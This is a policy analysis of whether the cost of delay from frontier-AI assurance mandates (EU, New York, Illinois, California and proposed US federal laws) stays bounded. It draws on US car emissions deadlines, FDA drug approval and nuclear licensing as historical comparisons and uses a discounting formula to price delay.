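# Whether the cost of delay from AI assurance mandates stays bounded

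## What counts as a bounded cost of delay?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Legislators need a definition that courts can apply, so they base it on the amount of computation used in training. In California, New York and Illinois, the threshold is more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. An assurance mandate legally requires a developer to give evidence that a model is acceptably safe, such as test results, an outside auditor's report, or a written argument that the developer's safeguards will hold.

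Some mandates demand only evidence that developers already know how to produce. Others would be technology-forcing rules, which set a deadline for reaching a standard that existing technology cannot yet meet. The US car emissions deadlines of the 1970s are the textbook example. Such a rule gives firms a reason to look for a method they might otherwise not have pursued, but they may not find one before the deadline.

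The cost of delay is what people lose because an AI model arrives later than it otherwise would, before counting any safety gained. That cost is bounded if someone can state a ceiling for it in advance. A legislator who knows the ceiling can ask whether the extra safety is worth the largest possible loss. Without a ceiling, the legislator has to guess the worst case as well as the likely one.

### Disclosure, audits and gates

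Mandates differ greatly in how much delay they can cause. A disclosure requirement takes as long to meet as the documents take to write. An audit requirement takes more work, but the developer can sell the model during the audit. A gate blocks training or release until someone with authority accepts the evidence, so the delay lasts as long as the evidence falls short.

Gates and stop powers put the burden of proof on different parties. A gate requires the developer to show that a model is safe before releasing it. A stop power lets a government halt or recall a model, but the government has to show that the model is dangerous. If nobody can show either, only a gate keeps the model from being released.

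As of early December 2026, no statute in force at the EU or US federal level, or in California, New York or Illinois, requires a developer to show that a model is safe before releasing it. These jurisdictions' laws mostly require disclosure, with some auditing, and EU law also includes a stop power. Other jurisdictions, including China, have their own rules.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content (The Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the European Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million. The Commission's first formal step was to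 send providers requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In September a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026).

New York came closest to restricting release directly. The original Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, prohibited large developers from deploying a frontier model that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". It also required a yearly independent audit. According to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), amendments in March 2026 removed both provisions. From 1 January 2027, developers must instead publish a safety framework, report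 serious incidents, and publish a transparency report before or at the same time as deployment. They must also file a disclosure statement before they develop or deploy a model in the state, but the statement covers company names, addresses, owners and contacts, so this requirement does not prevent the release of an unsafe model.

Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. In *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note that the state went a step beyond California and New York by requiring an independent third party to check compliance every year. Under the engrossed bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, from 2028 the auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with the act's framework and disclosure duties, describes any material deviations and assesses internal controls. The developer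 then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. The audit covers the developer's conduct over a year rather than each model before release, and nothing in the audit provision requires the developer to wait for the auditor before releasing a model.

California's SB 813, which became law on 9 September 2026, sets up a system of state-designated "independent verification organizations" with the expertise to assess AI risks. The statute, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), does not require developers to undergo an audit "as a condition of developing, deploying, or operating" a model, though the title of CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* could suggest otherwise. The state's binding duties on frontier developers come from an earlier law, SB 53, which covers published safety frameworks, incident reports and whistleblower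 protection. Governor Newsom has since asked experts to assess stronger measures by 16 November, including on-site verifiers and a government-verified "kill switch", according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*.

### Gates before Congress

Some bills before Congress would block a model's release until requirements are met, and two of them differ on whether the delay is bounded. The American AI Security Act, which two House members introduced on 10 November 2026, would have the National Security Agency (NSA) review covered models before release. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports a review period of 30 days with one possible extension of 30 more, and permission to deploy if the government misses its own deadline. This limits the review to 60 days, but deployment would also generally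 depend on carrying out the NSA's recommendations, and the limit doesn't cover the time the developer needs to do that. If the agency recommended a safeguard that nobody yet knew how to build, the delay could outlast the review by any amount.

The other proposal sets no time limit. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced companion bills in September to create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Under the House version, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, developers could not train, modify or fine-tune advanced systems, or deploy unreleased ones, until the department was fully staffed and had established the required safety rules. Staffing depends on appropriations and confirmations, so the pause could continue for reasons unrelated to the safety of any model.

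Most of the other federal proposals would give the government power to halt AI models. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported that it was still in committee on 26 November. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes emergency authority over models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", but the sponsors have not yet published the bill text. The AI developer Anthropic has circulated a narrower draft that would let the government block a release only if there is an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*.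 Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, so some of these proposals may advance in 2027. The present administration's executive order of 2 June instead sets up voluntary testing and states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing.

The US government has already taken models off the market once without any of these powers. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, Anthropic halted access to two of its models on 12 June 2026 because of US export controls and restored it on 1 July. The delay lasted 19 days, and export control law does not require anyone to show that a model is safe.

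### What gives way when a developer misses the standard

If nobody can meet a standard by its deadline, the authorities may extend the deadline or weaken the standard. The product then stays on sale, and the harm that the rule was meant to end continues for a while. This is roughly what happened with cars. Americans could still buy them, but breathed dirtier air for some years longer than Congress had planned. Alternatively, the authorities may enforce the rule, which keeps the product off the market and delays any benefits it would have had.

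A fair comparison between cars and AI has to specify whether the standard is enforced or relaxed when companies can't meet it in time. People who argue that AI mandates would be a small burden because the car deadlines were have usually compared a car standard that was relaxed with an AI standard that would be enforced. The car extensions are comparable to an AI mandate whose regulator grants waivers. Such a mandate causes almost no delay, but people live with an unproven model for longer. Withholding a model is comparable to banning the sale of any new car until its exhaust is clean enough, which the United States did not do.

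Relaxing a standard to avoid delay can do more harm than the delay would. With cars, the continuing harm was smog, whose effects were familiar and came on gradually. With a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, the continuing harm might be much larger than anything lost by waiting. Some proposals therefore don't allow the standard to be relaxed. A risk ceiling, for example, caps the chance of catastrophe that a developer may run in a given period, and the regulator must withhold the model for as long as the estimated risk exceeds that cap.

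A single statute can allow a model's release after one kind of failure and block it after another. Under the American AI Security Act, release could go ahead if the government's review were late, but would generally be blocked if the developer failed to carry out the recommendations. Estimating the bill's cost of delay would require knowing which failure is more likely.

### Three tests of boundedness

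The most direct test is whether the delay has a maximum length. A review with a fixed term and automatic release at the end passes, but a pause that lasts until a department has written its rules does not, nor does a standard that depends on a scientific advance. It also matters what the mandate blocks. If developers may train the next model while the current one is under review, a 60-day review leaves the public about 60 days behind, however many models are reviewed. If training has to stop during each review, successive delays can add up.

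A bounded cost of delay requires a limit on the yearly loss as well as on the length of the delay, because the yearly loss may keep growing. Going a year without a modest tool causes little loss, but each year without a technology that is spreading through the whole economy could cause a larger loss than the year before. If the delay lasts at most D years and the loss in any one year is at most L, the total loss during the delay cannot exceed L × D. Legislators can use this limit only if they know both D and L in advance.

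The remaining test is whether the loss can be recovered later. A hospital that gets a diagnostic system a year late may catch up to where it would have been, after which the delay causes no further loss. But a patient who died during the delay gains nothing when the system arrives. A country or company that was ahead and fell behind may keep incurring losses long after the delay ends, and the product L × D does not capture those later losses.

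### The postponement formula

Economists have a simple way to price a benefit that arrives late. They apply a discount rate, r, the yearly rate at which a later benefit counts for less than the same benefit now. Take a stream of benefits worth V at the moment it would have started, and let the whole stream start D years late. A benefit due t years after the start originally had the weight e^(−rt). It now arrives at t + D and has the weight e^(−r(t + D)), which is the old weight multiplied by e^(−rD). That factor is the same for every benefit in the stream, so the late stream is worth V × e^(−rD), and the loss is

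V(1 − e^(−rD)).

At 3 percent, a one-year delay loses about 3 percent of V. A 60-day delay loses about half of one percent.

| Delay | Loss at r = 1% | Loss at r = 3% | Loss at r = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.0% of V | 3.0% of V | 4.9% of V |
| 5 years | 4.9% | 13.9% | 22.1% |
| 10 years | 9.5% | 25.9% | 39.3% |
| 50 years | 39.3% | 77.7% | 91.8% |
| 100 years | 63.2% | 95.0% | 99.3% |

Under this formula, no delay can lose more than V, because the worst outcome is that the benefits never arrive. Even an open-ended gate therefore has a bounded cost. Each further year of delay also loses less than the one before. At 3 percent, the first year loses 3.0 percent of V and the eleventh loses 2.2 percent. The formula overstates the loss if the benefits can catch up, because it assumes that each one stays D years late forever. D is the delay to the benefits, which may be shorter than the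 delay to the model if something else, such as clinical trials or new power lines, would have held the benefits up anyway.

The formula treats a late benefit as a slightly smaller version of the same benefit, which is reasonable for money but much less so for people who die waiting. Suppose a technology would save b lives a year indefinitely. At a discount rate of r, the formula caps the loss from delay at b/r, but only because it discounts future lives. Someone who thinks a life saved in fifty years counts as much as one saved today will set r at zero. A delay of D years then loses b × D lives, which grows without limit as the delay lengthens.

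It also assumes that the stream arrives intact. If a delay costs a country or a company its lead for good, the stream that arrives later is smaller, worth V′ at its start, and the loss becomes V − V′e^(−rD). Most of that loss may depend little on the length of the delay, because a few months could be enough to lose the lead. If losing the lead leaves people worse off than if the model had never existed, V′ is negative and the loss exceeds V.

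The cost of delay also depends on the size of V, since 3 percent of an enormous sum is still enormous. V in turn depends heavily on how fast the benefits grow. At a 3 percent discount rate, benefits that stay flat at b a year are worth about 33b, so a year's delay costs roughly one year's benefit. If they grow by 2 percent a year, V is 100b and the same delay costs almost three times the first year's benefit. If they grow for ever at 3 percent or more, V has no finite value and the formula no longer gives an upper bound.

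## What did missed deadlines cost under the US car emissions rules?

On December 31, 1970, Congress gave car makers until the 1975 model year to cut emissions of hydrocarbons (mostly unburned fuel) and carbon monoxide by at least 90 percent from the levels allowed in 1970. Nitrogen oxides had to fall by 90 percent by 1976. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set the 1975 limits at 0.41 grams of hydrocarbons and 3.4 grams of carbon monoxide per mile, which a car had to meet for five years or 50,000 miles. Congress meant these limits to "force the state of the art".

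It had reason to doubt that the industry would move quickly on its own. In 1969 the Justice Department had sued the four largest manufacturers for conspiring to delay emission controls. The settlement barred them from sharing research on those controls. Vinsel argues in *Establishing the State of the Art* that this left little information available just as EPA needed to find out what was feasible.

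The rule worked as a gate. EPA had to certify cars before manufacturers could sell them, and it could not certify a car that exceeded the limits. The law offered a single way out, a one-year suspension, and EPA had to rule on any application within 60 days. The Administrator could grant the suspension only after finding that

- it was essential to the public interest or to public health;
- the applicant had made all good faith efforts to comply;
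- the applicant had shown that effective technology was not available in time;
- a continuing study by the National Academy of Sciences, and other information, had not indicated otherwise.

He also had to set interim limits for the year of the suspension, as strict as available technology allowed at reasonable cost.

### International Harvester v. Ruckelshaus

Volvo, International Harvester, Ford, Chrysler and General Motors all applied in the spring of 1972. EPA's Administrator, William Ruckelshaus, refused them on 12 May. Only one of the 500 test vehicles he had data on had met the limits, and it had not been driven for 50,000 miles. His staff adjusted the results for the lead content of fuel, wear and a mid-life replacement of the catalytic converter, a device that burns off pollutants in the exhaust. From the adjusted figures, he predicted that the manufacturers could comply. The Academy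 had concluded in January that the technology "is not available at this time", though it thought the larger companies might be able to comply under certain conditions.

The four American companies appealed, and the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled on 10 February 1973. Its decision in *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* rested on a comparison of two possible mistakes. EPA might refuse a suspension and then find that the cars could not comply, or grant one and later learn that they could have.

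The judges first considered the harm from wrongly granting a one-year suspension, which was extra pollution, and judged it "relatively modest". The Academy had found that a suspension would have a small effect on total emissions, even if the 1974 limits stayed in place. Those limits already required cars to emit 80 percent less hydrocarbon and 69 percent less carbon monoxide than uncontrolled cars. The court added that enforcing the 1975 limits might even make the air worse, because people would keep their older, dirtier cars for longer if the new models cost more and drove badly.

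The opposing concern was the economy. If the three big manufacturers failed certification, EPA could in theory shut down the industry, and the court noted that about one in seven American jobs depended on car production. That figure came from a speech by Senator Robert Griffin. The opinion also cites Griffin for the claim that 28 percent of the nonfarm workforce lived off the industry "and its products". Neither figure is an estimate of how many people would have lost their jobs. The judges wrote that EPA "would undoubtedly never" use its power to shut down the industry, and the bill's main sponsor, Senator Edmund Muskie, had told the Senate that Congress would step in first.

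The judges worried more that EPA would relax the limits too late. They rejected the argument of George Allen, an EPA official, that refusing a suspension was the safer mistake because the agency could still relax the limits later if nobody met them. Manufacturers needed about two years to tool up for a model year. If one of the big three could not comply in 1974, EPA would probably lower the standard to whatever that company could manage. A rival that had already tooled up for the stricter limits, which the judges thought would be Ford, would then be selling cars that performed worse, with nothing to gain from it.

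The court was inclined to agree with EPA that the standard was feasible if manufacturers could meet "basic demand" for new passenger cars, even with fewer models and engines to choose from. But EPA had never established whether factories could switch enough production to compliant models, and the court required EPA to do so. The court also ruled that the 1975 limits did not apply to light trucks, which International Harvester could not make clean enough.

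The court found that wrongly refusing a suspension carried a larger risk than wrongly granting one, and it allocated the burden of proof accordingly. The companies' test results were enough to show that the technology was unavailable, unless EPA could show that its method of prediction was reliable. EPA's forecast rested on one Ford, one Chrysler and one hypothetical General Motors car, and the court was not persuaded. It sent the case back to EPA and gave the agency 60 days to decide again.

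Which of the two mistakes ranked as worse depended heavily on the Academy's finding about emissions. If a year at the old limits had threatened severe or irreversible harm, the same method could have favoured refusing the suspension.

### The interim standards

Ruckelshaus granted the suspension on 11 April 1973. *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency Regarding Suspension* (Senate Committee on Public Works, 1973) includes a new, more cautious forecast. His staff estimated, at 95 percent confidence, that cars making up at least 66 percent of the industry's sales could meet the full 1975 limits. The minimum was 93 percent for General Motors, 55 percent for Ford, 26 percent for American Motors and International Harvester, and zero for Chrysler. Two months earlier, the court had considered Ford ahead of General Motors.

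Ruckelshaus did not think 66 percent was enough to satisfy basic demand, but production was the deciding factor for him. Putting catalysts on every car would take more than ten million in the first year, from companies that had never mass-produced the type required. He said he might have discounted the car makers' warnings, since they had an obvious interest in delay. But some of the catalyst industry's suppliers gave similar testimony, even though they stood to lose money from a postponement. He could not quantify the risk of stoppages and layoffs, but he judged that it outweighed a slight gain in air quality.

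He set two new tiers instead of returning to the 1974 limits. California, which accounted for about a tenth of US car sales, got limits strict enough to require catalysts on all passenger cars, so that every manufacturer would gain experience with them. Most models sold elsewhere could comply through engine changes.

| Grams per mile (1975 federal test) | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide | Nitrogen oxides |
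|---|---|---|---|
| Uncontrolled cars | 8.7 | 87 | 3.5 |
| 1974 federal limits | 3.0 | 28 | 3.1 |
| 1975 interim limits, national | 1.5 | 15 | 3.1 |
| 1975 interim limits, California | 0.9 | 9.0 | 2.0 |
| 1975 limits before suspension | 0.41 | 3.4 | 3.1 |

The suspension also helped Chrysler, the company that had done the least. In each year since the law passed, Chrysler had spent between a sixth and a tenth as much on emission control as Ford or General Motors, and about a third as much per dollar of sales. Ruckelshaus called this level of spending troubling, but Chrysler faced the same national interim limits as every other company. A company that expects such relief has less reason to invest in meeting the original deadline.

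### From one year to eighteen

The appeals court said its ruling did not support further suspensions. It wrote that the 1976 limits "cannot be breached, since they represent an absolute judgment of Congress", but Congress changed that judgment the year after the ruling.

By March 1975 the deadline for hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide had moved to 1977 and the one for nitrogen oxides to 1978. Constance Holden, in a *Science* article that also appears in the Congressional Record's *Clean Air Act* (1975), wrote that the industry had already won two delays and was asking for a third. She said the manufacturers really wanted a five-year freeze on the interim limits. President Ford had offered a freeze at somewhat tighter levels in return for a pledge on fuel economy. A later draft bill, held in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, would have kept the 1975–76 limits through the 1981 model year.

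Congress settled the deadlines in a 1977 law. According to EPA's *Milestones in Auto Emissions Control* (1994), the hydrocarbon deadline had already slipped to 1978, and the law moved it to 1980 and the carbon monoxide deadline to 1981. The law also postponed the nitrogen oxides limit to 1981 and loosened it to 1.0 gram per mile. New cars first met the amended standards in 1981, mostly with three-way catalysts, which treat all three pollutants at once.

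| Pollutant | Original limit (grams per mile) and model year | When that limit took effect | Years late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons | 0.41 by 1975 | 1980 | 5 |
| Carbon monoxide | 3.4 by 1975 | 1981 | 6 |
| Nitrogen oxides | 0.4 by 1976 | from 1994, in phases | about 18 |

The date for carbon monoxide is uncertain. *Regulatory Background on the U.S. Mobile Source Emission Control Program*, from MECA, the trade association for makers of emission controls, gives 1983. The usual account of a delay of a few years is wrong for nitrogen oxides, although the limit did tighten in the meantime. EHSO's *The History of Reducing Tailpipe Emissions*, a copy of an EPA text, lists limits of 3.1 grams in 1975, 2.0 in the late 1970s and 1.0 in 1981.

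### The extra pollution

By a rough calculation, the first suspension gave up about an eighth of the reduction in hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide that the original 1975 limits would have achieved. The calculation assumes that manufacturers sold ten million 1975 cars, a tenth of them in California, and that each car emitted exactly what its interim limit allowed for 50,000 miles. That fleet would release about half a million tonnes more hydrocarbons and 5.5 million tonnes more carbon monoxide than cars at the original limits. The same number of uncontrolled cars would have released about 4.4 million tonnes of hydrocarbons and 44 million tonnes of carbon monoxide. Real cars last longer than 50,000 miles and can emit more than the limit as they age, so the extra emissions could be higher.

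EPA's staff assessed how the suspension would affect air in regions that were going to need traffic restrictions to meet air quality standards. They expected no measurable difference in smog-forming oxidants in 21 of 26 regions, but no measurable difference in carbon monoxide in only 7 of 25. This implies that people in the other 18 would breathe measurably more carbon monoxide.

The effect on public health was much harder to estimate. Holden wrote in 1975 that very little was known about how different levels of air pollution affected health, and that nobody knew whether the final limits were the right ones. The authorities could therefore put a rough upper bound on the emissions from a year's suspension, but not on the resulting illness.

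The interim limits capped the yearly loss, L, in the earlier bound L × D, but not the number of years, D. If the 1975 interim limits had applied to every model year until 1980, the extra hydrocarbon emissions would have totaled about 2.6 million tonnes, and each further postponement would have added another half a million tonnes.

### A sales ban that never took effect

The missed deadlines did limited environmental harm, partly because cars were already much cleaner than before and partly because the interim limits made them cleaner still. The economic cost also stayed limited because EPA and Congress relaxed the standard each time the industry was about to miss it, so the law's ban on selling noncompliant cars never kept the industry's cars off the market.

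EPA forecast that cars making up as much as 34 percent of sales, or about 3.4 million out of ten million, might fail certification. If those cars had been kept off the market, Chrysler could have been left with nothing to sell. General Motors might have built more cars to fill the gap, but the court had doubted whether factories could switch that quickly. None of this happened, so evidence on the cost of withholding products has to come from rules that did withhold them, such as those for drugs, reactors and crops.

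For the same reason, nobody can say whether the industry's warnings of a shutdown were true. In 1973, by Ruckelshaus's summary, the manufacturers said that putting catalysts on all 1975 cars would cause "recurrent and widespread production stoppages". EPA then removed the requirement. In 1975 the manufacturers said the 1977 and 1978 limits would force them to drop some model lines and lay off workers, and Congress later postponed those limits too.

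Their narrower claims about catalysts proved too pessimistic. According to Holden, General Motors had said in 1973 that catalysts on its 1975 models were "really out of the question". Holden's account overstates the company's position, since it had told EPA that catalysts were feasible for California. But by March 1975, 85 percent of its cars had catalysts, far more than California alone required, and Holden's article mentions no stoppages as a result. However, General Motors could still leave catalysts off the models it had trouble with, which the original limits might not have permitted.

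Fuel economy also turned out better than some had feared. In 1973, Ford gave EPA data showing a 3.9 percent loss compared with its current production cars. But that November, Russell Train, who succeeded Ruckelshaus, predicted in a letter printed in the Congressional Record that catalysts would save petrol compared with the emission controls then in use. Holden reported that by 1975 the fuel savings more than covered the cost of the catalyst, because engineers no longer had to detune the engine to keep its exhaust clean.

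The technology still arrived after the deadlines were relaxed. But it is difficult to tell how much sooner three-way catalysts would have come if Congress had kept its deadlines, or how much later if it had set none. Gerard and Lave (2007), in *Experiments in technology forcing*, compare the emissions law with a 1969 federal mandate for airbags and argue that the way regulators implement such rules strongly affects which technologies companies develop and adopt.

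### How accurate are forecasts of regulatory cost?

People often cite cases like the catalyst to argue that industries exaggerate the cost of regulation. A common example is the 1990 law on sulphur dioxide from power plants. Early industry estimates were as high as $1,500 per ton removed, but by the end of the decade permits to emit a ton traded at about $150.

*On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 1999) compared cost forecasts with later assessments for 25 environmental and workplace safety rules. The forecast of total cost was too high for 12 rules and too low for 6. These were regulators' forecasts, and the paper treated industry figures only as a possible influence on them, so the results cannot show how much companies exaggerate.

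For EPA and workplace safety rules, regulators' forecasts of the cost per unit of pollution removed were too low about as often as they were too high, so the results don't mean that regulators usually overestimate unit costs. Total cost was often below forecast because the rule removed less pollution than expected, so its benefits were probably smaller too. Rules that used economic incentives, such as tradable permits, were the exception, with unit costs consistently lower than forecast. Unexpected innovation explained much of the overestimation in the sample as a whole.

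Later work has made the general finding look less secure. *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, 2021) describes the earlier evidence of overestimation as largely suggestive. The reviews behind that evidence covered small and often overlapping samples, and some counted only capital spending or used price changes as a stand-in for cost. The 2021 review covers 28 peer-reviewed studies of 13 major EPA rules. For nearly 70 percent of the rules, companies complied in ways substantially different from what EPA had expected. Only a few of the studies provide evidence on a rule's total cost, and power plants dominate this kind of research because they report the most data.

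For AI, this record is most relevant to the direct costs of a mandate, such as tests, audits and paperwork. Forecasts of those costs deserve some scepticism, particularly where developers are free to find cheaper ways to comply. The research is much less informative about the cost of delay. Harrington and colleagues left out indirect costs because they could not get figures for individual rules. Critics accuse regulators of ignoring these costs, which include discouraged investment and slower innovation. Harrington and colleagues do cite economy-wide models in which the long-run social cost of regulation exceeds direct compliance spending by 30 to 50 percent, but that estimate comes from industries that kept selling their products while they complied.

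## How long have approval rules held back drugs, reactors and crops?

In the United States, a company may not sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it, and a utility may not run a nuclear reactor without a federal licence. Many countries also require a permit before farmers can plant a genetically engineered crop. Unlike the car deadlines, these rules have kept products from people who wanted them, sometimes for decades, so they more closely resemble an approval requirement for AI models.

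### The two errors of a drug regulator

A drug regulator can approve a drug that turns out to be harmful, or hold back one that would have helped. The court in *International Harvester* weighed a similar pair of mistakes. Officials have more reason to fear approving a harmful drug, because it leaves identifiable victims who can sue and testify before Congress. A patient who dies while a drug is under review looks like anyone else who died of the disease, and the family may never learn that the drug existed.

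How much proof to demand depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Drug trials usually allow a 2.5 percent chance that a useless drug will pass. For pancreatic cancer, *Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It* cites an optimal figure of 23.9 to 27.8 percent, because dying patients lose little by trying a drug that doesn't work. The same reasoning supports a stricter standard for a product that could badly hurt people who never chose to use it.

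Thalidomide is the best-known case of an approval rule preventing harm. A West German company began selling the sedative in 1957, partly for morning sickness. By 1961 it had injured some 5,000 West German children, and the worldwide total was at least 10,000, according to *The Duogynon controversy and ignorance production in post-thalidomide West Germany*. The FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, refused to approve it because the evidence was inadequate (FDA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey*). Some American women still got the drug from doctors as trial samples, or from abroad. Discover's *The Heroine of the FDA* gives an estimate of 17 affected US births.

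The thalidomide scandal helped to pass the 1962 drug amendments, but Kelsey had blocked the drug under the older law. That law already required proof of safety and gave FDA at most 180 days to reject an application. The thalidomide application stayed open for about a year and a half because the clock restarted each time Kelsey found the evidence incomplete and the company resubmitted. Thalidomide is therefore good evidence for requiring safety approval before sale, but weaker evidence for the 1962 amendments, which required proof that a drug worked, gave FDA control over clinical trials and removed the 180-day limit.

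### What the 1962 amendments cost

The number of new drugs fell by more than half after the 1962 amendments. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, counted an average of 41.5 new chemical entities (drugs based on a compound not sold before) a year from 1951 to 1962, and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To estimate what would have happened without the amendments, he used data from 1948 to 1962 to fit a model that predicted the number of new drugs from prescription sales, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already developed. It predicted about 41 a year after 1962, so he attributed the whole fall to the amendments.

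Peltzman found little sign that the amendments had screened out bad drugs in particular. This matters because losing drugs that did not work would not have hurt patients. Demand for drugs from before 1962 did not fall much as doctors gained experience with them. Expert committees that chose drugs for public assistance patients in California and Illinois were no more likely to list newer drugs than older ones.

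He put the yearly loss from missing drugs at $300 to $400 million, plus about $50 million from weaker price competition. Even on pessimistic assumptions, the law saved consumers at most about $150 million a year on ineffective drugs, and he thought the true figure was less than half that. He estimated that, on balance, the law cost consumers about as much as a 5 to 10 percent tax on their drug purchases, and this loss recurs every year the law stays in force.

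Peltzman's result depends heavily on a forecast from 15 yearly observations. The number of new drugs had already dropped from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the amendments passed. Peltzman attributes that drop to changes in the drug market, and his model predicts a recovery that never came. If the number would have stayed low even without the amendments, they did much less harm than he estimated.

The article also leaves out drug safety, although *Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It* says it found no measurable improvement in safety. Peltzman studied safety separately and reported that including unusually harmful and unusually beneficial drugs increased the net cost.

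### The drug lag

Comparing countries avoids some of the guesswork about what would have happened without the law. *Introduction of new therapeutic drugs in the United States and Great Britain* (Wardell, 1973) found that nearly four times as many new drugs became available only in Britain as only in the United States between 1962 and 1971. This gap became known as the drug lag. Britain also had more injuries from new drugs, but these were a very small share of all drug injuries.

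The gap had narrowed by the 1980s but had not closed. *The drug lag*, which covers 1977 to 1987, counted 70 drugs available only in Britain and 54 only in the United States. The US lag was 1.9 years in both halves of the decade. Britain's lead ranged from 0.8 years for anti-infective drugs to 5.1 years for respiratory drugs.

Critics have estimated how many deaths the lag caused. One of their examples is beta blockers, which help protect people who have already had a heart attack. According to Econlib, European doctors could prescribe them from 1967, while Americans had to wait until 1976. The FDA was concerned that long-term use might cause tumours. Critics cited an estimate that the drugs saved at least 10,000 lives a year, which would imply about 90,000 deaths over the nine-year delay.

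That multiplication is unreliable for two reasons. American doctors had some access to beta blockers, because the FDA had approved one, propranolol, for irregular heartbeats in the late 1960s. The large trials that established the benefit after a heart attack also came only in the early 1980s, so doctors in 1967 would have had little reason to prescribe the drugs on the scale the estimate assumes.

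### Review deadlines and their side effects

Reviews of new drugs averaged about two and a half years between 1980 and 1992. Complaints from AIDS activists, other patients and drug companies led to the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, according to the Cato Institute's *How Have User Fees Affected FDA*. Companies began paying fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers, and in return the agency accepted deadlines. It later promised to decide 90 percent of applications within ten months. By 1997, review and approval took a third less time than before the act, according to *Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992* (Cantor 1997).

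For cancer drugs, the lag has since reversed. *Cancer Therapy Approval Timings, Review Speed, and Publication of Pivotal Registration Trials* found that 95 percent of new therapies approved between 2010 and 2019 reached the US market before the European market, with a median gap of 241 days. The FDA took half as long as its European counterpart to review them. Companies also usually applied in the United States first, so review speed does not explain the whole gap. The FDA later withdrew three of the drugs, and the European agency withdrew one.

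Deadlines may also cause mistakes. Daniel Carpenter of Harvard found that the FDA was 3.4 times as likely to approve a drug in the two months before its deadline as at other times in the review, according to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008). The FDA later pointed out errors in his data, and KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports the corrected figures he published. Of 88 drugs approved close to the deadline, 15 percent later received a severe safety warning or left the market, compared with 5 percent of 226 others. Those percentages represent only about a dozen drugs in each group, and the drugs approved near the deadline may have been harder cases.

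In *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* (2005), Philipson, Berndt and colleagues tried to compare the harm from delaying good drugs directly with the harm from approving unsafe ones. They estimated that faster access under the user-fee law saved 180,000 to 310,000 life-years. They put the loss from drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons at about 56,000 life-years, which they called an extreme upper bound.

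A single drug may have exceeded that bound. The FDA scientist David Graham and colleagues estimated in 2005 that the painkiller Vioxx, on sale from 1999 to 2004, had caused 88,000 to 140,000 serious heart attacks in the United States. If 44 percent of those were fatal and each victim lost 16 years of life, the deaths added up to more than 600,000 lost life-years. Another FDA official dismissed the deaths as the product of a mathematical model, and the FDA might have approved Vioxx even after a slower review. But Vioxx shows how one rare mistake can outweigh years of benefit from faster approval.

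### Reactors after Three Mile Island

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stopped issuing operating licences and did not grant another at full power until August 1980. This formal pause was fairly short, and the NRC licensed more than 40 reactors over the next nine years.

Construction slowed much more. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) found that US reactors under construction at the time of the accident typically took 2.2 times as long to build as those finished before it. Utilities had to redesign and rebuild parts of half-built plants to meet new safety requirements. The Tennessee Valley Authority began building Watts Bar 1 in 1973, but the reactor did not enter service until 1996.

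Regulation explains only some of this. Growth in electricity demand had slowed after the 1973 oil shock, and high interest rates made long projects very expensive. Utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered between 1974 and 1978, the years before the accident. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) traced over half of the rise in costs from 1976 to 1987 to "soft" factors such as supervising labour. Some of that supervision may have been a response to safety rules, so the finding does not show exactly how much regulation contributed.

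Local opposition could stop even a finished plant. Suffolk County, New York, refused to take part in an evacuation plan for the Shoreham reactor on Long Island. The NRC granted a full-power licence in 1989, but by then the utility had agreed with the state to close the plant, which never operated commercially.

Estimates of deaths from burning fossil fuels instead of using nuclear power depend on how much nuclear power is assumed would have been built. In *Nuclear Power Learning and Deployment Rates*, Lang (2017) estimated up to 9.5 million deaths worldwide. He assumed that costs would have kept falling and construction would have kept accelerating at their early rates until 2015, when nuclear power would have cost about a tenth of what it actually did. His figure covers everything that disrupted those trends in every country, so it doesn't isolate the effect of US licensing.

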